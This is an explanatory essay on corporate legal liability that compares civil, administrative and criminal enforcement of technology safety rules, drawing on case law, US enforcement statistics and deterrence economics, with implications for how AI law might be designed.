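# Why technology rules are rarely enforced by criminal penalties, and what this means for the design of AI law

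## Civil, administrative and criminal penalties for companies

A technology adoption rule is a legal rule on whether or how an organisation may use a technology or put it on the market. For example, aviation authorities must certify a type of aircraft before airlines may fly it, and carmakers must keep exhaust gases under a legal limit. Some governments now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When a company breaks such a rule, the people it has harmed can sue, a regulator can fine it or withdraw its permission to operate, and a prosecutor can sometimes charge it with a crime, though prosecution is by far the rarest of these outcomes.

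Perhaps criminal enforcement is rare because few technology adoption rules carry criminal penalties, or perhaps many do and prosecutors don't use them. The difference matters when drafting a law because a legislature can create a missing offence but has much less control over whether prosecutors use it.

The idea that few rules carry criminal penalties is doubtful for US federal law. *New Executive Order Offers Promising Solutions on Regulatory Overcriminalization*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that studies have estimated that the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of rules that federal agencies issue, contains 300,000 to 400,000 crimes. The estimate is uncertain (Congress's own research service gave up trying to count) and covers every subject agencies regulate. Still, knowing violations of many clean-air requirements are crimes, and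 so is shipping an adulterated drug. The idea fits vehicle safety better. A carmaker that fails to recall a dangerous model faces civil penalties, and prison is mainly for those who mislead the regulator about a defect that has killed or badly injured people. Misleading the regulator in this way is an information offence, the crime of lying to a regulator or hiding from it what the law requires a company to disclose.

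So the statute book varies from field to field. The claim that prosecutors seldom use the offences they have is on firmer ground.

### What each kind of penalty involves

Civil liability is the duty to pay damages to those harmed. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the state without a criminal conviction. It is usually called an administrative fine when a regulator sets it. Criminal liability means being guilty of an offence. The table shows the general rules, mostly for the United States, but individual statutes depart from them.

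| | Civil liability | Civil penalty or administrative fine | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The people or firms harmed, alone or as a class | A regulator or a government lawyer | A public prosecutor |
| Who decides | A judge or jury | The regulator, subject to appeal, or a court | A court, with a jury in serious cases |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
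| State of mind | Usually negligence; none for many claims over defective products | Often none, though intent tends to raise the amount | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness; none for some public-welfare offences |
| Sanctions | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages | A fine, often with an order to stop or repair | Fine, restitution, forfeiture, probation; prison for individuals only |
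| Side effects | Internal documents become public in litigation | Possible suspension of permits; a worse record in the next case | A criminal record; possible or automatic loss of licences, public contracts and access to public programmes |

A company cannot go to prison, so its direct punishment is money, whether the penalty is civil, administrative or criminal. Much of what a conviction adds comes from other laws that attach consequences to it. A health-care company convicted of defrauding Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, loses access to federal health programmes for at least five years. After a conviction under the Clean Water Act, the plant where the violation happened cannot take federal contracts until the environmental regulator certifies that the company has corrected the cause. Agencies can also bar a contractor without a conviction if they have good enough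 evidence of misconduct, so the difference between criminal and other penalties is smaller than it looks, although exclusion may be automatic after a conviction.

Who may impose civil penalties is now disputed in the United States. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial-markets regulator, seeks civil penalties for fraud, so the agency can no longer impose those penalties through its in-house judges. European regulators commonly set administrative fines themselves, and the company can then appeal to a court.

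### How a company can be guilty

Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a company has no mind. To convict a company, a court therefore needs an attribution rule, which specifies whose acts and state of mind count as the company's.

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of an offence if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This rule is very broad. The employee may be quite junior, and an instruction from head office not to commit the offence is generally no defence. Originally, at common law, a corporation could not commit a crime at all. According to the textbook chapter *Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations* (Open Casebook), legislatures in the nineteenth century began to write economic offences punishable by fines, some of them expressly covering corporations.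 The Supreme Court upheld one such statute in 1909 in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, where the railroad's traffic managers had paid a sugar refiner secret rebates on the published freight rates. The Court took respondeat superior, the civil doctrine that makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs, and went "only a step farther" by applying it to crime.

Courts still disagree about whether prosecutors may combine what several employees separately knew to prove what the company knew. This matters for complicated technology because one engineer may know that a sensor fails and another may know that the software relies on that sensor, while no one knows both facts.

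English courts took the opposite approach. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco branch charged full price for washing powder that a poster advertised at a discount, because the branch manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the manager was a separate person from the company. A company could be guilty only through the people who form its "directing mind and will", in practice the board and the few people to whom it delegates its full authority. A small firm whose owner makes every decision easily meets that test, but a multinational usually escapes liability because the relevant decisions are made several layers below the board.

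Parliament has since widened the rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant part in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The legal news service Lexis+ reported that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 expands that test; the bill the government introduced in 2025 extended it to all offences. Under Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, a company is also criminally liable when someone acting for it commits a listed offence, unless the company proves it had reasonable safeguards.

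### Managers who did not know

These rules attribute a person's guilt to the company. In a few fields, US courts can also convict a manager for a violation that other people in the company committed, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The doctrine rests on two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew anything was wrong. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had removed the need to prove such knowledge and had put the burden on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

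John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was much further from the violation. Federal inspectors found rodents in Acme's warehouses in Philadelphia and then Baltimore. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about the problem, but a later inspection still found signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that dependable subordinates were in charge of sanitation, and was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, six to three, because Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and he had failed to do so. A manager who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

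In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives of an Iowa egg producer after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors had not established that either knew the eggs were contaminated. The case rested on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes closer than anything else in US federal law to punishing a manager for presiding over an unsafe operation. But the doctrine covers only food, drugs, medical devices and some environmental statutes, and vehicle-safety law has no equivalent.

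### Deferred and non-prosecution agreements

US prosecutors who have a case against a company often settle it without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge in court and then suspends it, commonly for about three years. The company accepts a written statement of facts, pays a penalty, promises to cooperate against individuals and reforms its internal controls, sometimes supervised by an outside monitor. The prosecutor asks the court to dismiss the charge if the company keeps its promises, but can resume the case if it breaks them, with the facts already admitted. A non-prosecution agreement involves similar promises, but the prosecutor files nothing, so no judge is involved. In a declination with disgorgement, prosecutors drop the matter and the company gives up its profits from the wrongdoing.

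Judges in the United States have little power to scrutinize deferred prosecution agreements. In a 2016 case about the aerospace company Fokker Services, a federal appeals court ruled that a judge may not reject such an agreement for being too lenient. England, which adopted these agreements in 2014, has a stronger check because a judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair.

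Critics think the practice has badly weakened the criminal law. The law professors Diamantis and Thomas (2022), in *But We Haven't Got Corporate Criminal Law!*, argue that the biggest offenders trade "paltry fines and empty promises of reform" for an escape from criminal procedure, and conclude that the United States has no corporate criminal law at all. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, found that 15% of the agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders.

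The professors' conclusion is too strong for the years since they wrote. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), all eight settlements since 2022 with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more included a guilty plea. Agreements have also become less common. Gibson Dunn counted eight deferred prosecution agreements and six non-prosecution agreements in 2025. Guilty pleas made up 76% of all corporate settlements that year, a share that has hardly changed since 2022, according to the firm's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026).

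### How many companies the United States prosecutes

The best official count comes from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Its *Organizations Section* reports that federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The yearly figure has ranged from 80 to 132 since 2016. Public Citizen puts the figure for 2000 at 304.

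Two thirds of the 110 organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and about 7% had publicly traded shares. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows that at least one related individual was under separate indictment in 62% of the cases. Juries convicted nine of the organisations, and the other 101 pleaded guilty. The median fine was $500,000, but the mean was $38 million because a handful of cases had very large fines. For example, fourteen organisations paid fines for air-pollution offences, with a median of $77,500 and a total of $525 million. Nearly all of that total probably came from Toyota's truck subsidiary, Hino Motors, which received a criminal fine of about $522 million in March 2025 for cheating on engine-emissions tests.

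Only some of these cases concern technology adoption rules. Environmental crimes are the largest group, with 41 cases, but they include river pollution and wildlife offences as well as offences involving engines. Food, drugs, agricultural and consumer products together account for five cases. No category isolates unsafe technology, but probably a few dozen cases at most involve it.

The Commission counts only convictions, so figures for agreements have to come from other tallies, which differ considerably. Gibson Dunn found 74 corporate settlements of all kinds in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* lists only 34 for 2025: 21 guilty pleas, five declinations, five non-prosecution agreements and three deferred prosecution agreements. Gibson Dunn probably found more because it searched more thoroughly for cases from local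 US Attorneys' offices, which took part in 85% of the cases on its list. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* count of 12 corporate guilty pleas and at least six deferred prosecution agreements partway through 2026.

Regulators bring far more cases against companies than criminal prosecutors do. Violation Tracker, a public database of corporate offences and other violations, holds 685,000 cases from 25 years, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Philip Mattera on Tracking Corporate Crime*. That is about 27,000 a year, compared with an average of 107 organisations a year in the federal sentencing figures since 2016, a ratio of roughly 250 to one. The ratio is crude because the database also includes criminal cases and covers state and some local agencies, while the Sentencing Commission's figures are federal only. Correcting for these differences would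 lower the ratio, though hardly to anything near parity.

Civil enforcement also rises and falls, and at the federal level it is now low. The SEC brought five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal year 2026, the lowest first-half figure in at least 16 years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports that Public Citizen has counted at least 162 corporate enforcement actions that the Trump administration cancelled in its first year back in office, and 14 more that it halted. Public Citizen is a campaigning organisation that opposes the administration's policy, but the SEC figures come from a separate database and also show a decline. Relying on civil penalties therefore does not protect a rule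 from a government that loses interest in enforcing it.

These figures don't measure how often corporate crime goes unpunished, because nobody knows how many companies commit crimes. Diamantis and Thomas cite a necessarily rough estimate that about 5% of corporate crime is ever detected. A low number of convictions could mean that companies obey the law, that violations go undetected, that prosecutors can't prove their cases, or that they settle cases they could have proved. The figures also exclude state prosecutions, including one of the gravest of recent years, in which the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire. And a company may accept a large civil penalty because it fears prosecution, an effect of criminal law that criminal statistics don't record.

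### Federal policy since 2025

On 9 May 2025, President Trump made the reluctance to prosecute regulatory crimes official policy. Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (Trump, 2025), states that criminal enforcement of such offences "is disfavored". Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know or can be presumed to know what a regulation requires, willingly disobey it, and thereby cause or risk substantial public harm. For strict-liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind (mens rea), agencies should consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. Each agency had a year to publish a list of its criminal regulatory offences, with the penalty and required mens rea for each, and the order strongly discourages prosecution of any offence not listed. New regulations with criminal consequences should state the mens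 rea for every element of the offence.

It is uncertain how much this order protects technology companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote at the time, in *Executive Order on Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, that its impact was not yet clear. The order does not repeal any offence, and it covers federal regulations that carry a criminal penalty, which on its face leaves out crimes that Congress wrote directly into a statute. It also exempts national security and defence rules. Agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should also consider the harm risked and whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry. A large manufacturer with a compliance department will find it hard to claim that it did not know the regulations it is subject to. The order most affects liability without knowledge, which was the basis for Dotterweich's and Park's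 convictions.

Some agencies are moving in the same direction. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed deleting the explicit reference to criminal liability from its rules on leaking confidential supervisory information. The law firm Sidley (2026) describes this as a shift away from criminal enforcement.

Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the single policy that the Justice Department has applied since 10 March 2026 to all corporate crime except antitrust offences. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a recent criminal record. A company that narrowly misses those conditions gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three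 years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range. For all other companies, prosecutors choose the form of the settlement and can reduce the fine by at most 50%.

The first "near miss" came in October 2026. Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment, had sold to a Russian weapons manufacturer in breach of sanctions and export controls, and told the government only when a news outlet was about to publish the story. According to Sidley, the company forfeited about $488,000 and paid a criminal fine of the same size. It also paid about $1.5 million in a civil settlement with the Treasury, more than the two criminal payments combined.

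Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* that the department offers this leniency "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". However, the department has also granted leniency to accused individuals or dropped the charges against them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Common Dreams.

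Fraud is the exception to the general retreat. The administration created a National Fraud Enforcement Division in 2026, and its head, McDonald (2026), in *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities*, expected it to have about 500 lawyers and staff by late August. McDonald's priorities are fraud on the public and on government programmes, health care, tax, trade, and corporate misconduct. They do not include unsafe technology, and the nearest entry, under health care, covers companies that "deceptively market unsafe products and services". Under a directive of 1 October 2026, the division's prosecutors must give great weight to ten factors when they choose corporate cases. Sidley reports that these include management involvement, concealment from government agencies, and harm to at least 25 victims or losses of at least $25 million. Even if a dangerous product hurts many people, a company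 that is candid with its regulator about the danger falls largely outside these priorities.

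## Why civil penalties are the usual choice

A company has a reason to obey a costly safety rule if disobeying would cost it more, whether the money goes to a regulator or a criminal court. Economists have based much of the case for civil penalties on this point. The best objections concern cases where the company can't pay a large enough penalty, or where the people who decide whether to obey don't pay it themselves.

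### The expected penalty

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice: people offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, turn this idea into a rule for setting fines. Let p be the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, and F the size of the penalty, counting everything the firm has to pay because of the violation. The expected penalty is p × F. A firm that cares only about money takes care when

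p × F > the amount it saves by not taking care.

A legislature that wants the firm to bear the full harm it causes, H, should therefore set

F = H ÷ p,

since the expected penalty then equals H.

Suppose a carmaker can save $150 million by skipping a testing programme. Skipping it would cause $200 million of harm to other people, and the authorities detect and penalise one in ten such violations. If the fine equals the harm, the expected penalty is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million, so the carmaker gains $130 million on average by skipping the tests. To raise the expected penalty to $200 million, the full amount of the harm, the fine has to be $200 million ÷ 0.1, or $2 billion. Testing is then cheaper than skipping the tests. If the tests cost $250 million, the carmaker would still skip them. In this model, that is the right result, because the tests would cost more than the harm they prevent.

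The formula works the same way for civil and criminal fines. A fine only moves money from the firm to the state, whereas prison costs the state money and harms the prisoner, with no matching gain for anyone. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should add prison only when the largest fine offenders can pay is too small to deter them. They explain prison for theft and robbery this way, since the police catch few thieves and most of those they catch have little money. On this reasoning, a fine suits a rich company that breaks a safety rule.

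Actual fines may be far too small. Polinsky and Shavell thought that fines for corporate breaches of health and safety rules were often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporate offenders averaged 33% of the harm, but this excluded restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

### When a company cannot pay enough

If the carmaker has only $500 million in assets, a $2 billion fine deters it no more than a $500 million fine would. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $50 million, a third of what it saves by skipping the tests. The authorities would have to catch more than 30% of violations before testing became cheaper.

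A fine large enough to deter a company may be more than the company can pay. Coffee (1981) named this problem the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. In his example, a corporation worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime that the authorities detect 8% of the time. The fine needed to deter the crime is $12.5 million, which is more than the corporation has. Economists also call this the judgment-proof problem, after the title of a 1986 article by Shavell. The threat of prison can still deter an individual who can't pay a fine, but a company can't be imprisoned.

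Coffee expected the trap to be common because most corporate crimes are easy to hide. People who use a toxic product may never learn what made them ill, and it is hard to tell who dumped chemicals in a river. He thought price-fixing was easier to detect because it involves many firms and employees. Prosecutors of regulatory offences often have to prove intent, which further lowers the chance of a conviction. The gains can also be very large, as when a company avoids a recall by not reporting a design defect.

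Large listed companies, however, could pay far more than the authorities ask, so the trap does not explain why deterrence is weak for them. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee 2022) cites law professor Brandon Garrett's calculation that fines on public corporations between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $40 million. When the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the share price rose 1.8% on the day. Coffee warns against reading too much into such rises, because the price often falls earlier, when investors first hear that enforcement is likely. The trap matters more for small firms, and for harms so large that even a big firm could not cover them.

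The formula also requires a value for p, which nobody has. According to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, no statistics show whether corporate crime is rising or falling. Coffee cites research on the internal records of several large multinationals, which found at least two recorded cases of misconduct per firm per week. If that is typical, p is probably low, but a legislature can't set a fine at H ÷ p without knowing p.

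The state can avoid both problems by penalising the dangerous act before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the state waits for the rupture, it needs a fine of $10 million, which the owner may be unable to pay. If inspectors can reliably find such tanks, a $1 million fine for using one deters equally well. Certification and permit rules work the same way, but they depend on inspectors recognising a dangerous design, which is harder with a new technology than with a storage tank.

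### When managers gain and shareholders pay

The model treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a manager may benefit from a violation that is bad for the company. Coffee's 1981 article describes head offices that demand, say, 15% more profit from a division and let its manager decide how to get it. If breaking a rule carries a 40% risk that the authorities catch the company, and obeying it carries a 50% risk that the manager misses the target and loses the job, the manager may be better off breaking the rule even though the violation is not worth the risk for the company.

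Loyalty, like ambition, can lead engineers to suppress bad safety results to save a project they have spent years on. In the 1970s, Ford engineers tampered with the cars the company had submitted for federal emissions tests, and Ford eventually paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties. Coffee doubted that senior management would have approved, if only because such tampering could not have gone undetected for long.

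The best reason to fine companies is the economists' argument that a large enough fine will make a company police its own managers. This is only partly right, because managers can hide misconduct from their employer as well as from the state, and a company with little to fear from fines won't look very hard. Shareholders have little reason to press it to look harder. Coffee's 2022 article reports that the three largest asset managers own more than 23% of the shares in large US companies. One of them, State Street, holds about 10,000 stocks, so a fine on any single company barely affects its clients.

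Civil and criminal fines share these weaknesses. Replacing a civil fine with a criminal one of the same size does not change the company's assets, the manager's bonus or the shareholders' indifference.

### The argument that criminal liability for companies is redundant

In 1996 the law professor Vikramaditya Khanna concluded that corporate criminal liability serves almost no purpose, and Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes reached a similar conclusion that year. Friedman (2000), in *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability*, summarises their reasoning before disputing it. They reason that a court can't imprison a corporation, and that a legislature can attach the remaining penalties (fines, probation, exclusion from public contracts and loss of licences) to civil proceedings. In their view, proof beyond reasonable doubt exists chiefly to keep innocent people out of prison, so when nobody faces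 prison, requiring it only makes enforcement slower and less certain.

Khanna (2022) updated the argument in *What Rises from the Ashes?*. Criminal law once had an advantage because only prosecutors could act for the public, but US agencies have had civil enforcement powers for about a century. Many can now issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents and testimony before any lawsuit begins. Khanna thinks this often makes information easier to gather in civil cases, where the constitutional limits on criminal investigations don't apply in the same way.

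The size of the penalties supports Khanna. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, Exxon reached a criminal settlement of $125 million, while a civil jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the courts later cut heavily. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for breaching US sanctions, and the civil share was larger than the criminal one. Coffee cites a set of 255 corporate criminal cases from 2001 to 2012, of which 47% ended without a criminal fine. PG&E, the California utility convicted of manslaughter over a wildfire, received a criminal fine of $3.5 million, according to *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a note in the *William & Mary Law Review*. The company also agreed to almost $2 billion in civil fines and settled with the victims of several fires for about $13.5 billion.

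Still, Khanna's claim is about what civil law could do, and a civil fine can match a criminal one only if the legislature allows it to be large enough. Criminal investigators also have some tools that regulators lack, such as wiretaps, an example from Open Casebook, which raise the chance of discovering a violation and so raise p. Investigators who can threaten individuals with prison can also offer them leniency for testifying against the company. They could still do this if the law allowed criminal charges only against individuals and not against companies.

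### Spread-out knowledge and the cost of proof

A large company can do something dangerous even though no single person in it knew enough to be guilty. Khanna writes that there is usually "scant evidence" that executives had the necessary state of mind. Coffee makes a related point about huge banks in *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, a getAbstract Journal interview about the 2008 financial crisis. He says their decisions are so diffuse that it is hard to attribute one to a single person. He thinks the larger problem is that prosecutors' offices are no match for such institutions.

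PG&E's guilty plea shows how difficult it is to hold an individual criminally responsible for a company's crime. Bill Johnson, the chief executive who entered the plea, took responsibility on behalf of 23,000 employees but had not worked for the company at the time of the fire. His predecessor, Geisha Williams, was in charge then, but presumably had done nothing that would amount to manslaughter or arson under California law.

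This explains why so few executives are convicted better than it explains why so few companies are. To convict a company, US federal prosecutors need to show only that one employee, at any level, was guilty, though the narrower English rule was a much bigger obstacle before the recent reforms. A regulator enforcing a strict-liability rule doesn't have to prove that anyone was guilty, only that the product broke the standard.

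The model gives a way to measure what difficult proof does to deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell consider the chance that a court wrongly clears a guilty firm (call it a) and the chance that it wrongly penalises an innocent one (b). The expected penalty for breaking the rule, over and above what an innocent firm already risks, is then

(1 − a − b) × p × F,

where p is now the chance of detection alone. If half of the guilty firms that the authorities detect escape because proof is too hard, and no innocent firm is penalised, the $2 billion fine deters only as well as a $1 billion fine would with perfect courts. The legislature would have to double it to $4 billion. A civil case with a lower standard of proof can therefore deter more than a criminal case with the same fine.

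The lower standard of proof also raises the risk of penalising innocent firms, so its benefit is smaller than it appears in the example. Nearly all companies convicted in US federal courts plead guilty, so prosecutors rarely have to prove their case at trial. The difficulty of proof probably matters most earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to open a case and what settlement to accept.

### Arthur Andersen and the harm to bystanders

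Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. As the SEC began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded documents. The Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The SEC does not accept audits from a convicted firm, so Andersen gave up auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

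Prosecutors became much more cautious about charging large companies, and deferred prosecution agreements became common in the years that followed. Yet Andersen was an unusual defendant. An auditor depends on its reputation and needs the regulator's permission to work, and Andersen's clients had started to leave before the trial. BNP Paribas, by contrast, pleaded guilty and continued to operate as a bank. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction.

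Civil penalties also hurt bystanders. Coffee points out that shareholders lose the same money whether a fine is civil or criminal, and that few people call ordinary damages unjust for that reason. PG&E's customers ended up bearing the costs of wildfire prevention and insurance, and any money the company pays in fines, civil or criminal, can't be spent on repairing power lines. A conviction mainly adds the automatic loss of licences and contracts. A legislature worried about another collapse like Arthur Andersen's could make those losses discretionary and still allow companies to be convicted.

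### Lawful activities and overdeterrence

Most technology adoption rules govern things the public wants, such as cars, aircraft and medicines, and the law tries to make them safer without stopping their sale. In the economic model, a fine set at H ÷ p works like a price. A company can go ahead if the benefit is greater than the harm, and it has a reason to look for cheaper ways to reduce the harm.

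If the penalty is too high, companies may spend too much on avoiding it or drop useful products. Open Casebook gives the example of a bank that breaks money-laundering rules if it tells its regulator too little and privacy rules if it tells too much. When the line is unclear and the penalties for both offences are severe, the bank will spend more on compliance than the public gains from it. Junior employees may also commit offences that directors did not intend. Even when the employee acts intentionally, the crime is more like an accident for the board, which can make such crimes rarer but never rule them out.

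Overdeterrence is a reasonable worry about prison for honest mistakes, but it is hard to believe that corporate fines averaging 0.04% of market value deter too much. Treating fines as prices also assumes that the harm can be measured in money, and many people would reject the idea that a company may cause foreseeable deaths as long as it pays for them.

Civil rules can also deter too little. If a company escapes liability by meeting a standard of care, it has no financial reason to consider the harm it still causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, owners of cars that comply with emissions rules pay nothing for the pollution their cars still emit, so they drive too much. Strict liability for all the harm would correct this, and it fits fines and damages much better than prison, which the law generally reserves for people at fault.

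### Protected incident reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share safety warnings more widely. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

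Opponents of prosecution often cite aviation, arguing that people who fear criminal charges won't report near misses that others could learn from. The argument is sound, but it doesn't favour civil penalties over criminal ones, since aviation's reporting system also shields people from fines and suspended licences. The system also doesn't protect a company that knowingly sells a dangerous machine. A legislature could copy the system and still make it a crime to hide an accident or lie about one.

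Some economists argue that severe corporate penalties can also discourage a company from monitoring its staff, since anything it finds may become evidence against it. The usual remedy is a lower penalty for companies that confess. Coffee (2022) finds that companies rarely confess even then. He argues that prosecutors should stop giving credit for compliance programmes that have failed and reserve leniency for conduct that helps to deter crime, such as handing over the individuals responsible.

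### The politics of corporate crime laws

Congress has made much corporate conduct a crime, even though business groups are among the most effective lobbyists in the United States. Khanna's *Corporate Crime Legislation* (2004) argues that many companies prefer a new corporate crime to the alternatives. Most such laws follow a series of scandals during or around an economic downturn, when Congress has to be seen to act. A new corporate crime satisfies the public, but prosecutors rarely use it and the fines are modest. New civil liability, or criminal liability for managers, would be worse for these companies. Khanna concludes that people who want stronger deterrence of corporate wrongdoing should favor replacing some corporate criminal liability with civil and managerial liability.

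This would explain why the United States has so many regulatory crimes but so few prosecutions. As evidence, Khanna reports that corporations rarely lobby against new criminal liability and focus instead on civil liability and civil agencies' budgets. That pattern fits the theory, though companies might also stay quiet because they don't want to be seen defending corporate criminals.

Politics can also be a reason to keep criminal enforcement. A civil agency usually regulates one industry, works with the same companies every year and may become too close to them. Arlen (2022) argues that the Justice Department is harder for any one industry to capture because its work covers the whole economy. Khanna acknowledges the risk and proposes a new civil agency that would pursue serious corporate wrongdoing in every sector. The United States has no such agency, so for now prosecution has the advantage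 Arlen describes, at least under a government willing to prosecute.

### Condemnation, and prison for managers

Friedman objects that Khanna, Fischel and Sykes count only deterrence, when criminal law also expresses a community's judgment that an act was wrong. Corporations have public identities separate from those of their owners and employees, and they take moral positions in public, so Friedman thinks the community can condemn them too. A civil judgment cannot express that condemnation, however large the sum.

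Khanna answers partly with history. The first corporate defendants, in seventeenth-century England, were municipalities that had failed to repair bridges or clear roads. Courts held them criminally liable because public nuisance happened to be a crime and there was nobody else to hold responsible. For about 300 years, corporate criminal liability grew by filling gaps of this kind, with little regard to blame. Khanna concedes that this history doesn't settle what the doctrine is good for now.

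If a conviction shamed companies in a way that a civil penalty doesn't, their share prices should fall further when prosecutors are involved. Khanna finds no large difference in the studies, and suspects that investors react to how serious the misconduct was. This weakens the claim that condemnation deters companies, but not Friedman's claim that some conduct deserves condemnation whether or not it deters anyone. Deferred prosecution agreements also pose a problem for Friedman's view, because they let companies avoid a public trial and much of the condemnation that comes with it.

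The case for prison is stronger when the defendant is a manager. A court can fine an executive, but the company or its insurer will usually pay. Khanna suggests banning such insurance and indemnities for some kinds of wrongdoing, as US law essentially does with indemnities for foreign bribery. Even then, few managers could pay for the harm that a defective aircraft or drug can do. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, prison becomes worth its cost in this situation. Insurance cannot protect managers from serving a prison sentence, and South Korea has relied on that threat since 2022 for managers of firms where workers die. Sentences may not need to be long. If people are deterred mainly by the shame of going to prison, as Polinsky and Shavell think possible, a likely short sentence can deter more than an unlikely long one.

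*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* goes further and argues for punishing only the individuals who chose the criminal conduct. Coffee disagrees, because senior managers can press their subordinates for results without asking them to break the law. A company that faces punishment also has a reason to find the culprits and hand them over. When prosecutors can't convict senior managers, Coffee proposes withholding incentive pay from all of them while the convicted company is on probation. This wouldn't require naming any individual, and the loss would fall on people who could have stopped the misconduct.

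### Why outright bans are different

Criminal penalties are much more common where the law bans an activity altogether, as many countries do with human cloning and chemical weapons. The prosecutor then mainly has to prove that the defendant did the forbidden thing, whereas in a case about a car or an aircraft, the court has to decide whether the maker was careful enough. Overdeterrence is also hardly a concern with a ban, because the legislature wants to stop the activity entirely.

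In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a general offence, practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and also convicted two colleagues. The court found that they had forged ethical approval documents. Prosecutors could easily identify who had made the decision because He had announced the births himself.

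Implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo was not a specific crime in China until March 2021. It now carries up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

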